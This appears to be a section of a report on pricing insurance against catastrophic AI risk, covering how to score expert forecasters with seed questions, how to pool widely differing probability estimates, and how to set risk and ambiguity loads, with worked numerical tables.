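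An insurer that used only such questions would therefore give much of the weight to the companies it might insure. Being right about the pace of AI matters because the 2026 panel's estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was about 12 times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. But being right about the pace does not show who is right about the danger at a given pace, on which the two groups in the tournament still differed sixfold.

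### Candidate seed questions

Benchmark results are the easiest seed questions to write. Scores are numerical and come out throughout the year, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel already forecasts one of them, METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). The survey that Epoch AI analyzed shows how respondents answer such questions.

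| Benchmark | Best score at the time of the forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

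Epoch AI notes that scores on these benchmarks are quite strongly correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability. Ten benchmark questions may therefore provide little more evidence than one or two, for the reasons Calleo's simulations showed. The questions also distinguish poorly between forecasters, since those who expected human-level AI before 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

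Even when an outcome is a clear number, an analyst should specify its source and date in advance. Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. For an expert whose 95% point was 70%, the correction would have moved the result from below that point to above it.

Developers' ratings of their own models relate more directly to danger, but they make bad seed questions because the developer controls the answer. OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025, which left one of the survey's questions without an answer.

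A simple total of AI incidents mostly measures how many stories journalists report and volunteers record, and most recorded incidents are misinformation or deepfakes. A narrower count would be more relevant, such as the number of AI failures next year that interrupt service at more than 100 companies, or the number of lawsuits that claim more than $10 million for such a failure. Both numbers are likely to be small, so each year would give little information.

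Cybercrime loss totals are published in dollars every year. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. In the 2026 survey, the median specialist expected $25 billion for 2026 with slow AI progress and $31 billion with rapid progress. For 2031, the medians were $46 billion and $70 billion. The FBI totals include only what victims report, and much of the money is lost to fraud that needs no AI. But they bear directly on an insurer's business, and an analyst can turn them into several questions by asking about each type of crime separately.

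Losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025, which would give about $26.6 billion for 2026. The analyst could check the experts against this trend by adding it to the panel as an extra member, with a range based on past errors. Individual forecasters failed to beat the trend in the tournament, so an expert who cannot beat it on the seed questions has not shown much skill, even with a good calibration score.

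Controlled studies of how much AI helps attackers offer the test questions closest to the risk being priced. SaferAI also hopes to predict this effect. Researchers give some novices an AI model and others only ordinary tools, and an analyst could ask experts to predict what share of each group will complete a task, such as a laboratory procedure or a break-in to a test network. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study in which superforecasters and biology experts badly underestimated this kind of help, so such questions can expose a mistake that most of a panel shares. Evidence of dangerous capabilities was also one of the few things that both sides in the 2023 study said would change their minds.

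Such trials are expensive and few. Developers run some of them and may not publish the results, which their employees may already know. Laboratory success also doesn't account for an attacker's motives or the chance that the police will intervene. An insurer could pay for part of a trial in return for the right to question its own panel before the trial, which would probably cost less than a panel whose forecasts nobody can score.

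| Candidate | Answers available each year | Connection to an insured catastrophe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Dozens | Weak | One shared cause |
| Counts of serious failures at many companies | A few | Strong | Small numbers, uneven reporting |
| Cybercrime losses | About ten, by type of crime | Moderate | Mostly ordinary fraud |
| Trials of help to attackers | A few trials, several answers each | Strong for deliberate attacks, weak for loss of control | Cost and secrecy |

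A set of 20 questions might contain two on benchmarks, five on cybercrime losses, four on serious failures and nine from trials. The analyst could test whether skill carries over by scoring each expert separately on the four types. One year of answers would be too few, but with several years of answers, or results shared among several insurers, the analyst could find out whether experts who do well on cybercrime losses also do well on trials. If they do not, there is little reason to think either skill extends to an event that has never happened.

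Until a panel passes that test, the scores can justify dropping experts whose ranges miss most of the answers, but not preferring a well-calibrated expert who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 over an equally well-calibrated one who puts it at 1 in 100.

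## Combining estimates that differ by orders of magnitude

When experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, the price depends heavily on the rule for combining them. Suppose an insurer asks five experts for the chance of a full-limit loss on one policy in the coming year. They answer 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The policy limit is $500 million, more than the $300 million reported for OpenAI but closer to what a leading developer might want.

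| Rule | Pooled chance of a loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 2.22% | $11.1 million |
| Geometric pool, equal weights | 0.10% | $0.5 million |
| Median | 0.10% | $0.5 million |

The median, which is the middle answer, nearly matches the geometric pool here only because each answer is a tenth of the one before.

The rules give similar results on ordinary questions. If one expert says 30% and another says 80%, the linear pool gives 55% and the geometric pool 57%, as Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) show in *Every pooling rule has its world*. Results on such questions are therefore little help in choosing a rule for rare events.

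### The linear pool and expected loss

The linear pool is correct if exactly one of the experts is right and each is equally likely to be that one. Tammet and colleagues derive this from the ordinary rules of probability. The analyst multiplies each expert's estimate by the chance that the expert is right, and adds up the results. For the panel, the expected loss is:

(1/5 × $50,000,000) + (1/5 × $5,000,000) + (1/5 × $500,000) + (1/5 × $50,000) + (1/5 × $5,000) = $11,111,000

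An insurer that allowed only $500,000 for claims would have a one-in-five chance of charging a hundredth of what it needs. That risk of undercharging is the main reason to use the linear pool for pricing. The classical model also combines estimates with a linear pool. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) uses a linear pool of eight specialists to model cyber risk because it preserves their disagreement.

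The weakest assumption is that the experts are equally likely to be right. If the insurer gives the expert who estimated 1 in 10 only a 2% chance of being right and divides the rest equally among the others, the pooled probability falls to 0.47% and the expected loss to $2.4 million. That expert's estimate still contributes 42% of the pooled probability.

### The geometric pool and shared evidence

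Each expert's answer may be a noisy estimate of one true rate, as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The geometric pool is then a good guess at the rate, but it is too low for setting a premium, because the chance that the true rate is much higher adds more to the expected loss than the chance that it is much lower takes away. If the experts' errors are independent and about as large as the spread of their answers suggests, the probability to use for pricing is about 0.38%, nearly four times the geometric pool.

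A better argument for the geometric pool concerns new evidence. Suppose the insured AI model fails a safety test, and everyone agrees that such a failure is ten times as likely in a year with a loss as in a year without one. Each expert's odds of a loss (the chance of a loss divided by the chance of no loss) then rise tenfold. The analyst could pool the old estimates and update the result, or ask the experts to update their estimates before pooling them.

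| Rule | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 18.5% | 12.6% |
| Geometric pool | 1.0% | 1.0% |

With a linear pool, the expected loss is $63 million if the developer discloses the failed test before the experts answer and $93 million if it discloses the test afterwards, so it would pay less by disclosing early. Dietrich and List (2014) warn in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that someone could exploit this effect by choosing when to release information.

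Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, reply that the weights should change when evidence arrives. If one of two equally good judges of horses thought it likely that a horse had won yesterday, and the newspaper confirms it, that judge has earned more weight. The statistician Howard Raiffa showed in 1968 how much more:

new weight = old weight × expert's probability for the evidence / pooled probability for the evidence

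Suppose the test fails in 50% of years with a loss and 5% of years without one. The 1-in-10 expert's estimate then implies a 9.5% chance of failure, and the 1-in-100,000 expert's implies 5%. After a failed test, their weights change from 20% each to about 32% and 17%, and the linear pool gives 18.5% whether the analyst pools before or after updating. Changing the weights fits the assumption that one expert is right, because the failed test is evidence about which one. The order matters only if the analyst keeps the old weights.

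Dietrich and List also limit the case for the geometric pool to experts who have the same information but interpret it differently. If several experts reach 90% from separate evidence, together they should be more than 90% sure. The analyst should then multiply the experts' odds, after allowing for the probability they all started from. For the panel, a starting probability of 1 in 100 gives a chance of about 1 in 9 million, while 1 in 10,000 gives 92%. AI experts read much of the same material and may never have shared a starting point, so this rule is unusable here.

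Forecasting researchers have improved the geometric pool's tournament scores by extremizing it, which means multiplying the logarithm of the pooled odds by a number above 1 to push probabilities away from 50%. A multiplier of 1.5 would reduce the panel's expected loss from about $500,000 to $16,000, but no tournament has tested extremizing on events this rare.

A similar dispute arose over *Dissolving AI Risk*, which used the geometric mean to estimate the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI system at about 1.6%. A critic objected that the geometric mean is the wrong way to combine probabilities across different possible worlds, where the linear pool is appropriate.

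### The median and extreme answers

The median's main advantage is that an extreme answer has little effect on it. The table shows how the pooled probability responds to changes in the panel.

| Change to the panel | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.22% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Highest expert says 1 in 2 | 10.2% | 0.16% | 0.10% |
| Lowest expert says 1 in 10 billion | 2.22% | 0.01% | 0.10% |
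| Highest expert leaves | 0.28% | 0.03% | 0.055% |

The linear pool is sensitive to high answers and the geometric pool to low ones. A single answer of zero makes the geometric pool zero, whatever the other answers are, but only lowers the linear pool. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this power over the geometric pool a veto. Seven participants in the 2022 tournament answered zero for extinction from AI.

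An expert can still move the median by crossing to the other side of it. If the lowest expert said 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 100,000, the median would rise tenfold to 1%. If a majority of the experts give the same estimate, that estimate is the median, whatever the others say. For example, if three experts said 1 in 100,000 and two said 1 in 10, the median would give an expected loss of $5,000 and the linear pool would give $20 million. Using the median would be a mistake if most of the panel worked for companies that wanted cheap insurance.

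Medians also may not add up across causes of loss. Suppose one expert sees a 10% chance of a loss from a cyberattack and none from a faulty model, a second sees the reverse, and a third sees no chance of either. The median chance is zero for each cause but 10% for a loss from either cause. If premiums were based on these medians, two separate policies would be free but a combined one would not.

*Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that the median is better calibrated than the mean when the experts are independent and well calibrated. Neither condition is likely to hold for a panel on AI catastrophe, because AI experts learn from each other and most experts in past studies had poor calibration scores. The median fairly summarizes what a typical panel member thinks, but an insurer needs the mean because it has to pay the claims.

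### No rule has every desirable property

Elkin and Pettigrew compare pooling rules by properties people might want them to have. They also consider keeping the experts' opinions as a set instead of combining them.

| Property | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Set of all the opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| If all experts agree on an event's probability, the result is the same | Yes | No | Yes |
| An event's probability depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event | Yes | No | Yes |
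| Shared evidence has the same effect before and after pooling | No | Yes | Yes |
| If all experts think two events are independent, so are the results | No | No | Yes |
| No expert thinks the group would buy too dear or sell too cheap | No | No | Yes |

A rule that produces a single set of probabilities can have all three of these properties only if it adopts one expert's opinions. In the early 1980s, Aczél and Wagner, and separately McConway, proved that only linear pools have the first two. Madansky had proved in 1964 that a linear pool with fixed weights treats shared evidence consistently only if one expert has all the weight.

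The proof needs at least three possible outcomes. If the insurer asks only whether a full-limit loss will happen, the geometric pool has the first three properties. It loses the first two when the insurer divides losses into layers.

Dong and colleagues cite several statisticians who reply that a pooled probability is nobody's belief, so it need not behave like one person's. That may satisfy a scientific panel that only wants to summarize its members' views. But an insurer has to act on the pooled number as if it were its own belief, and customers could exploit any inconsistency.

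The linear pool's failure to preserve independence can help an insurer. Suppose the insurer covers two developers, and each expert gives both the same chance of a loss and thinks the losses are independent. Multiplying the pooled probability by itself gives a 0.05% chance that both happen. Averaging the experts' figures for a double loss gives 0.20%, four times as much, because a loss at one developer would suggest that the 1-in-10 expert is right. Elkin and Pettigrew warn that a group whose pooled opinions link events in this way may accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Dietrich and List doubt that a group must always preserve independence, particularly when the independence is accidental. An insurer that believes one of its experts is right should use the 0.20% figure.

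### Whether performance weights should remove the highest expert

The expert who estimated a 1-in-10 probability accounts for 90% of the linear pool. Without this expert, the pooled probability falls eightfold to 0.28%, and the expected loss falls from $11.1 million to $1.4 million. Removing the expert with the lowest estimate raises the pooled probability only to 2.78%. For this panel, choosing weights mainly means deciding how much weight to give the expert with the highest estimate.

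Recruitment can have the same effect. If a fifth of all qualified experts would estimate the probability at 1 in 10, a random panel of five has a one-in-three chance of including none of them. For a random panel of 50, the chance is about 1 in 70,000.

Performance weighting also often excludes experts by giving them zero weight. If the cut-off left only one member of this panel, the expected loss could be anything from $5,000 to $50 million, depending on which expert remained.

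An expert whose ranges miss most of the seed answers seems a poor choice to set 90% of the price, but the calibration score does not show the direction of the errors. An expert who always overestimates harm gets the same score as one who always underestimates it equally. If the 1-in-10 expert's answers to seed questions about losses were too low, removing that expert would probably move the price in the wrong direction.

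The insurer could therefore remove the expert with the highest estimate only if that person scored very badly on the seed questions and had overestimated harm on them. Likewise, it should remove the expert with the lowest estimate only if that person scored very badly and had underestimated harm. It should adopt both rules before seeing any answers to the target question. It could also publish the price with and without the extreme estimate.

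Access to evidence may be a better reason to favor someone. Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of an intelligence agency whose head has read every report, while each officer has read only some. The group could sensibly adopt the head's opinion. On an AI panel, one member might have seen a developer's unpublished test results. Showing the results to everyone would be better still, but if the developer refuses, the analyst has to weigh that member's knowledge against the member's possible interest in a low price.

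### Averaging distributions or quantiles

When experts give full distributions, the analyst must also choose what to average. The linear pool takes each loss amount and averages the probabilities the experts give it. The alternative is to take each probability and average the experts' quantiles, which are the losses they think have that probability of not being exceeded. Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, call the two methods vertical and horizontal averaging, after the directions on a graph.

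Each expert on the panel thinks the policy will pay either nothing or $500 million. Suppose the analyst averages their estimates of the loss that has a 5% chance of being reached. The 1-in-10 expert's estimate is $500 million and the other four experts' estimates are zero, so the average is $100 million. The table shows the results for other amounts.

| Loss of at least | Chance when averaging distributions | Chance when averaging quantiles |
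|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2.22% | 10% |
| $200 million | 2.22% | 1% |
| $300 million | 2.22% | 0.1% |
| $400 million | 2.22% | 0.01% |
| $500 million | 2.22% | 0.001% |

Averaging the experts' probabilities and averaging their quantiles both give an expected loss of $11.1 million. But averaging quantiles makes $100 million the most likely size of loss, although no expert thinks a loss of that size is possible. It also puts the probability of a full-limit loss at 1 in 100,000, the lowest figure any expert gave. A reinsurer that covered only the part of the loss above $400 million would have an expected loss of $2.2 million if probabilities were averaged and $1,000 if quantiles were averaged.

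Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, proves that averaging quantiles never gives a wider spread than averaging distributions, where the measure of spread is the variance. For two experts, the variance of the linear pool is:

average of the experts' variances + (difference between their means)² / 4

Averaging quantiles leaves out the disagreement between experts, so the combined range is equally narrow whether or not they agree. If one expert's 90% range runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11, averaging quantiles gives 5 to 6, which lies outside both (Cooke and colleagues). The linear pool, which averages the experts' probability distributions, covers both ranges.

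Cooke also extended his earlier test of averaged quantiles from 33 studies to 49. Averaged quantiles had calibration scores below 0.05 in 28 studies, compared with two for equal-weight linear pools and three for performance weights.

*Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) found that averaging quantiles did better than a linear pool, which averages probabilities, on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) cites a proof that a linear pool of well-calibrated forecasts is always too wide, and finds no consensus on the best rule for combining forecasts. The extra width may do more harm than good when economists forecast next year's inflation, because they use the same data and mostly give similar answers, but a panel whose members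 differ by a factor of 10,000 needs it.

Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that the errors in experts' single best guesses have fat tails, meaning that extreme errors are common enough to distort an average. Adding more experts makes the average of these guesses worse, but it helps when the experts give probability distributions instead. An insurer should therefore not average best guesses of the dollar cost of a catastrophe. Averaging probabilities is safer because none can exceed 100%.

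### Leaving the disagreement unresolved

The risk analyst Granger Morgan and others argue against combining experts' distributions unless a policy decision requires it. An insurer eventually needs a single price, but it could first carry all five estimates through the calculation and see which decisions depend on them. Suppose a safeguard costs $2,000 a year and halves the chance of a loss. Even on the lowest expert's estimate, it saves an expected $2,500 a year, so it is worth buying whichever expert is right.

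If the insurer wants a price that no expert thinks too low, it must charge $50 million a year before expenses. If it wants reinsurance for the whole limit at a price that no expert thinks too high, it can pay at most $5,000. Keeping the whole set of estimates has every property in the table above, but here it would prevent almost any trade. As Elkin and Pettigrew acknowledge, an expert who knew the method could also stretch the range almost at will by submitting an extreme number, and there is no settled way to give that expert less weight.

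*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* calculates the mean and the median of the specialists' estimates of how well a security measure works, each with equal weights and with weights for self-rated expertise. It then uses the most cautious of the four results. For the five-expert panel, the same approach would give the linear pool's 2.22%, since the median is lower.

The insurer could also treat the panel as two schools of thought. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites research that found AI experts polarized into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. If the two highest estimates on the panel belong to a worried school and the other three to a skeptical one, the average probabilities are 5.5% and 0.037%, which give expected losses of $27.5 million and $185,000. The price then depends on how likely the insurer thinks each school is to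 be right.

| Chance that the worried school is right | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| 40% (its share of the panel) | $11.1 million |
| 10% | $2.9 million |
| 1% | $0.5 million |

Separating the schools shows how much weight a price implicitly gives each one. An insurer that prices from the median, at $0.5 million a year, charges as if the worried school had only about a 1% chance of being right. A regulator or reinsurer could ask the underwriter to defend that 1%, which is easier to argue about than a choice between two kinds of average.

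## Charging for uncertainty and disagreement

Expected loss is only part of a premium. Many actuaries set the risk load in proportion to the standard deviation, a measure of how far yearly losses tend to fall from their average:

premium = expected loss + load × standard deviation + expenses

If a policy pays its full limit with probability p and nothing otherwise, the standard deviation of the payout is the limit times √(p(1 − p)). The five experts in the previous section gave estimates from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000. The linear pool of these estimates is 2.22% and the geometric pool is 0.1%. The table shows prices for a $500 million limit with a load of 0.2 and no expenses.

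| Pool | Expected loss | Standard deviation | Risk load | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 2.22% | $11.1 million | $73.7 million | $14.7 million | $25.9 million |
| Geometric, 0.1% | $0.5 million | $15.8 million | $3.2 million | $3.7 million |

The expected losses differ by a factor of 22, but the premiums by only a factor of seven. For rare events, the standard deviation grows roughly with the square root of the probability, so a probability 100 times higher raises the risk load only about tenfold. Risk load therefore makes up a larger share of the premium when the probability is lower, 86% with the geometric pool compared with 57% with the linear pool.

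The size of the load depends on what capital costs. Walker and Dietz (2012), in *Ambiguity and insurance*, set out a formula by the actuary Rodney Kreps that starts from the capital an insurer must hold to pay claims beyond its premiums. European rules require enough capital to keep the chance of running out within a year to 1 in 200. If the insurer's results follow a bell curve, it needs capital equal to about 2.58 standard deviations. If investors want a return of 8.4% a year on it, the load for a policy standing alone is 0.084 × 2.58 / 1.084, or 0.2 standard deviations.

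### Why disagreement does not average out

Insurers normally reduce risk by selling many small policies instead of one large one. Suppose the insurer replaces the $500 million policy with 100 policies of $5 million each, and that claims on them are independent given the true probability of a claim. If the insurer knows that this probability is 2.22%, the standard deviation of its total loss falls from $73.7 million to $7.4 million.

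It does not know that, however. It has five estimates and, under the linear pool's assumption, each is equally likely to be right. If the highest is right, the insurer should expect ten claims a year, costing $50 million. If the lowest is right, it should expect one claim in a thousand years. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, has one part for luck and one for disagreement:

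variance of total loss = average variance if each expert is right + variance of the experts' expected losses

With n policies that share a total limit of $500 million, and with amounts in millions of dollars, this becomes:

variance = (500² / n) × average of p(1 − p) + 500² × variance of p

For this panel, the average of p(1 − p) is 0.0202 and the variance of p is 0.00153. With 100 policies, luck contributes 50.5 to the variance of the total loss and disagreement contributes 381.6, which gives a variance of 432 and a standard deviation of 20.8. Selling more policies reduces the variance of the average loss per policy, but only the part due to luck, because the part due to disagreement does not depend on the number of policies.

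| Number of policies (total limit $500 million) | Standard deviation if the insurer knows p is 2.22% | Standard deviation if any of the five experts may be right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $73.7 million | $73.7 million |
| 10 | $23.3 million | $29.8 million |
| 100 | $7.4 million | $20.8 million |
| 1,000 | $2.3 million | $19.7 million |
| No upper limit | 0 | $19.5 million |

Disagreement adds nothing to the standard deviation of a single policy, as the top row shows. Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, explain why with two experts who put the chance of a loss at 10% and 30%. An insurer that trusts them equally faces a 20% chance of a loss on one policy, just as it would if both had said 20%. With two policies, the chance of a loss on both is 5%, compared with 4% if both experts had said 20%, because a loss on one policy makes the expert who said 30% more likely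 to be right.

With a load of 0.2, the premiums on the 100 policies should total $15.3 million. An insurer that took 2.22% as certain would charge $12.6 million, and one that took 0.1% as certain would charge $0.8 million. So for many small policies, the choice between the two pools again changes the price by a factor of about 19, compared with a factor of seven for one large policy, where luck accounts for most of the risk.

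### Losses that strike many policies at once

The 100 customers may also use the same AI model. In the table below, part of each customer's risk comes from a failure that makes every policy pay its full limit, and the rest comes from failures that affect customers separately. Each customer's total chance of a claim stays the same.

| Share of each customer's risk that comes from a common failure | Standard deviation if the insurer knows p is 2.22% | Standard deviation if any of the five experts may be right |
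|---|---|---|
| None | $7.4 million | $20.8 million |
| 10% | $24.1 million | $29.9 million |
| 50% | $52.1 million | $53.0 million |
| All | $73.7 million | $73.7 million |

When the insurer knows the probability, a shared failure that accounts for only a tenth of the risk more than triples the standard deviation. Once shared failures account for half the risk, disagreement among experts hardly changes the standard deviation. Disagreement then affects the price almost entirely through the expected loss, so the choice of pooling method matters more than any extra charge for uncertainty.

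AI policies may also pay out in the same years as the insurer's other policies. Suppose an insurer's existing business has a standard deviation of $100 million, and it adds one AI policy with a $50 million limit and a 2.22% chance of a claim. Kreps's formula gives a load of about $54,000 if the new policy is uncorrelated with the rest of the business, and about $346,000 if the correlation is 0.2. An insurer that already covers cyberattacks and professional mistakes should therefore charge more for AI cover than one that insures only crops.

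### Holding capital against the worst estimate

Standard deviations describe rare, all-or-nothing losses poorly, so calculating capital directly is useful. The next table applies the 1-in-200 rule to the 100 policies, assuming no common failures, and shows how much money the insurer needs, including its premiums.

| How the insurer treats the chance of a claim | Claims it must be able to pay | Money needed |
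|---|---|---|
| Certain to be 0.1% | 1 | $5 million |
| Certain to be 2.22% | 7 | $35 million |
| Equally likely to be any of the five estimates | 16 | $80 million |
| Safe whichever expert is right | 18 | $90 million |

The bottom row follows Walker and Dietz's rule, which requires the insurer to pass the test on every estimate it considers credible. They call the resulting addition to the price an ambiguity load, where ambiguity means uncertainty about a probability. Here the rule adds only $10 million of capital to the linear pool's requirement, which costs about $0.8 million a year at an 8.4% return. But the most worried expert's estimate alone determines the capital required. If that expert said 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 10, the insurer would need $315 million of capital.

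*Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance* tests a more flexible rule on conflicting hurricane models for Florida and Dominica. The rule's ambiguity load depends on the insurer's attitude to ambiguity. The paper also finds that blending the models before setting the price can make an insurer behave as if it liked ambiguity. The geometric pool has a similar effect here, because it merges five conflicting estimates into one low number. The insurer then holds $5 million against losses that one of its experts expects to average $50 million a year. Most pricing methods make no allowance for this kind of uncertainty, according to *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* (Bradley, 2024).

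### How actuaries and underwriters price disagreement

Insurance professionals charge more when experts disagree, but they rarely use a formula. Hogarth and Kunreuther asked members of the Casualty Actuarial Society, the professional body for actuaries in property and liability insurance, to price a one-year warranty on a computer part that cost $100 to repair. Some actuaries read that experts agreed on the chance of a breakdown, while others read that experts disagreed and that the best estimate deserved little confidence. The breakdowns either occurred independently in each computer or came from a manufacturing flaw that would affect every computer or none. The table gives the median price for 100,000 computers as a multiple of the expected loss, calculated from figures in Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*.

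| Type of breakdown | Experts | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Agree | 1.1 | 1.05 | 1 |
| Random | Disagree | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| All computers or none | Agree | 1 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| All computers or none | Disagree | 10 | 11 | 2.5 |

Each figure comes from only 14 to 22 actuaries, but the pattern is strong. Disagreement raised prices most when the event was rare and would hit everyone, which is also the case for a fault in a shared AI model. Five of the six actuaries who refused to insure at all had been given that combination.

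Under the standard deviation formula, disagreement should not affect the price when all the computers fail together, because the insurer in effect faces a single risk. The actuaries' extra charge therefore had another basis. Of the 70 who wrote down their reasoning, only five used a standard deviation or variance. Another 15 multiplied the expected loss by a safety factor, and one noted "want 20% hedge". Some of the extra charge may have been correct, because a best estimate can be lower than the average of the experts' opinions. An actuary who took the AI panel's median of 1 in 1,000 as the best estimate and applied the table's multiple of ten would charge $5 million on the $500 million limit. That is still less than half of the linear pool's expected loss, so the actuaries' usual extra charge would not make up for starting from the median.

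Kunreuther and colleagues also surveyed underwriters, who quoted premiums for a 1% chance of a $1 million loss from a leaking underground storage tank, an expected loss of $10,000.

| What the experts agreed on | Average quote |
|---|---|
| Both the probability and the size of the loss | $17,500 |
| Only the size of the loss | $27,000 |
| Only the probability | $24,400 |
| Neither | $32,300 |

Reinsurers showed a similar pattern in a separate survey, but only 9% of those contacted replied, so the researchers interviewed some reinsurers. Those interviewed would probably still offer cover at a higher price if experts disagreed about a probability, but they tended to refuse at any price if they suspected that they were missing an important fact. An AI developer that withholds its safety test results may therefore find it harder to buy cover than one whose results experts disagree about.

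Actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers each add their own margin, so an insurer can charge for the same uncertainty several times. If each adds 50% without knowing about the others, the final price is 3.4 times the expected loss. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that each state their adjustment so the company can see the total.

How experts express their uncertainty also matters. *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance* (Cabantous, 2007) surveyed 78 French actuaries, who charged more when experts gave conflicting numbers than when they agreed on a vague estimate. *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) found much less difference in an American experiment, in which 80 people working for insurers priced a possible $100,000 claim using estimates from two risk-modeling firms.

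| The two firms' estimates | Average premium | Median premium | Expected loss using the linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 1% | $1,281 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Both say 0.5% to 2% | $1,596 | $1,500 | $1,250 |
| One says 0.5%, the other 2% | $1,668 | $1,925 | $1,250 |

Average premiums were 25% higher when the estimate was vague and 30% higher when the estimates conflicted than when both firms said 1%. The difference between the vague and conflicting cases could be due to chance. Respondents charged somewhat more for conflicting estimates than for vague ones on floods and hurricanes, but less on house fires.

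Cabantous and colleagues describe the increases as aversion to ambiguity, but the average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, not 1%. An insurer that used the linear pool would therefore raise its price by 25% without any aversion. The average premiums were about 1.28, 1.28 and 1.33 times the expected loss, which leaves little for aversion to explain. The medians show a clearer surcharge. The researchers still found an effect when they repeated their test with the average probability, but they overstated it by using an expected loss of $1,125 instead of $1,250 (1.25% of $100,000).

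The two firms' estimates differed by a factor of four, while the AI panel's differ by a factor of 10,000. The experiments show that disagreement raises prices, but they don't provide a reliable price multiple for a gap that large.

### What a policy limit removes

Damage above the policy limit does not change what the insurer pays, so much of the experts' disagreement does not affect the price. They need to agree only on the chance that losses reach the limit and on the chances of smaller losses. The price also does not need to cover human extinction, because nobody would be left to make or pay a claim.

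Two experts might both see a 1% yearly chance of a $100 million loss and a 0.1% chance of a $20 billion loss, but put the chance of extinction at 1 in a million and 1 in 100 respectively. For a policy that pays at most $500 million, both forecasts imply the same expected payment of $1.5 million a year ($1 million for the smaller loss and $0.5 million for the larger). If one expert raised the chance of the $20 billion loss to 1%, the expected payment would rise to $6 million. The disagreements that matter most to an insurer are over events that cost from about $100 million to tens of billions of dollars, because courts and insurance companies would still be working afterward.

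Experts may disagree less about events of that size. Specialists and superforecasters nearly agreed about a $100 billion AI event in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, but differed widely about the death of a tenth of humanity in its 2022 tournament. The two studies used different panels, however, and individuals can differ widely even when group medians are similar. An insurer should still ask its own panel about insured losses rather than infer the answers from the panel's views on extinction.

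The choice of pool would matter much less if the experts' estimates were closer together. If the five experts had answered 1 in 30, 1 in 50, 1 in 100, 1 in 200 and 1 in 300, the linear pool would be 1.43% and the geometric pool 1.02%. With a load of 0.2, the linear pool would give a premium of $19.1 million, about a quarter more than the geometric pool's $15.2 million.

The total damage still matters if a larger disaster triggers more policies. A limit also means the premium gives the developer no reason to prevent damage above it.

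### Testing a market price

Based on conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few might cover a leading developer's catastrophic AI risks up to a limit of a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. On a $300 million limit, that is $18 million to $30 million a year. He expects that insurers would not offer cover much above $500 million. By comparison, he puts typical premiums at 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit for cyber insurance and 0.3% to 3% for technology companies' professional liability insurance.

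The linear pool gives a premium of 5.2% of the limit, or 6.1% if expenses take 15% of the premium. The higher figure is just inside Trout's range of 6% to 10%. The geometric pool gives 0.7%, at which catastrophe cover for a leading AI developer would cost about the same as ordinary liability cover for a software company. With a load of 0.2 and no expenses, a 6% premium implies a yearly chance of a full-limit loss of about 1 in 37, and a 10% premium implies about 1 in 18.

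Insurers may not believe the risk is that high, however, because the cost of capital alone could produce similar prices. Suppose the insurer sets aside enough money to pay the whole limit, with the premium covering part of it and investors supplying the rest. They want an expected profit of 8.4% on their share:

premium = (expected loss + 0.084 × limit) / 1.084

For a $500 million limit, this gives a premium of $49 million with the linear pool and $39 million with the geometric pool, or 9.8% and 7.9% of the limit. The premium would be 7.8% of the limit even if the expected loss were zero. Trout's range therefore does not show which pool insurers would favor. Nuclear insurers' minimum charge in the 1970s raised the same difficulty.

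Trout expects cover to run out near $500 million, which also suggests that capital matters more than the estimated probability. If the chance of a full-limit loss stayed the same, raising the limit would not change the expected loss per dollar of cover, but it would increase the load per dollar. For the insurer with a $100 million standard deviation in its other business, raising the limit on an unrelated policy from $50 million to $500 million increases the load from $54,000 to $4.8 million. The effect would be smaller for a very large insurer, or for a group of insurers that each take a share.

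Insurers often use a fixed part of their capital to back many unrelated policies, so they would rarely set aside a full limit for one customer. Trout's figures are also informal estimates, not prices anyone has paid. They are still the best available check on the panel's result, and they make a 0.7% premium look far too low to attract a cautious insurer.

### When the most optimistic insurer wins

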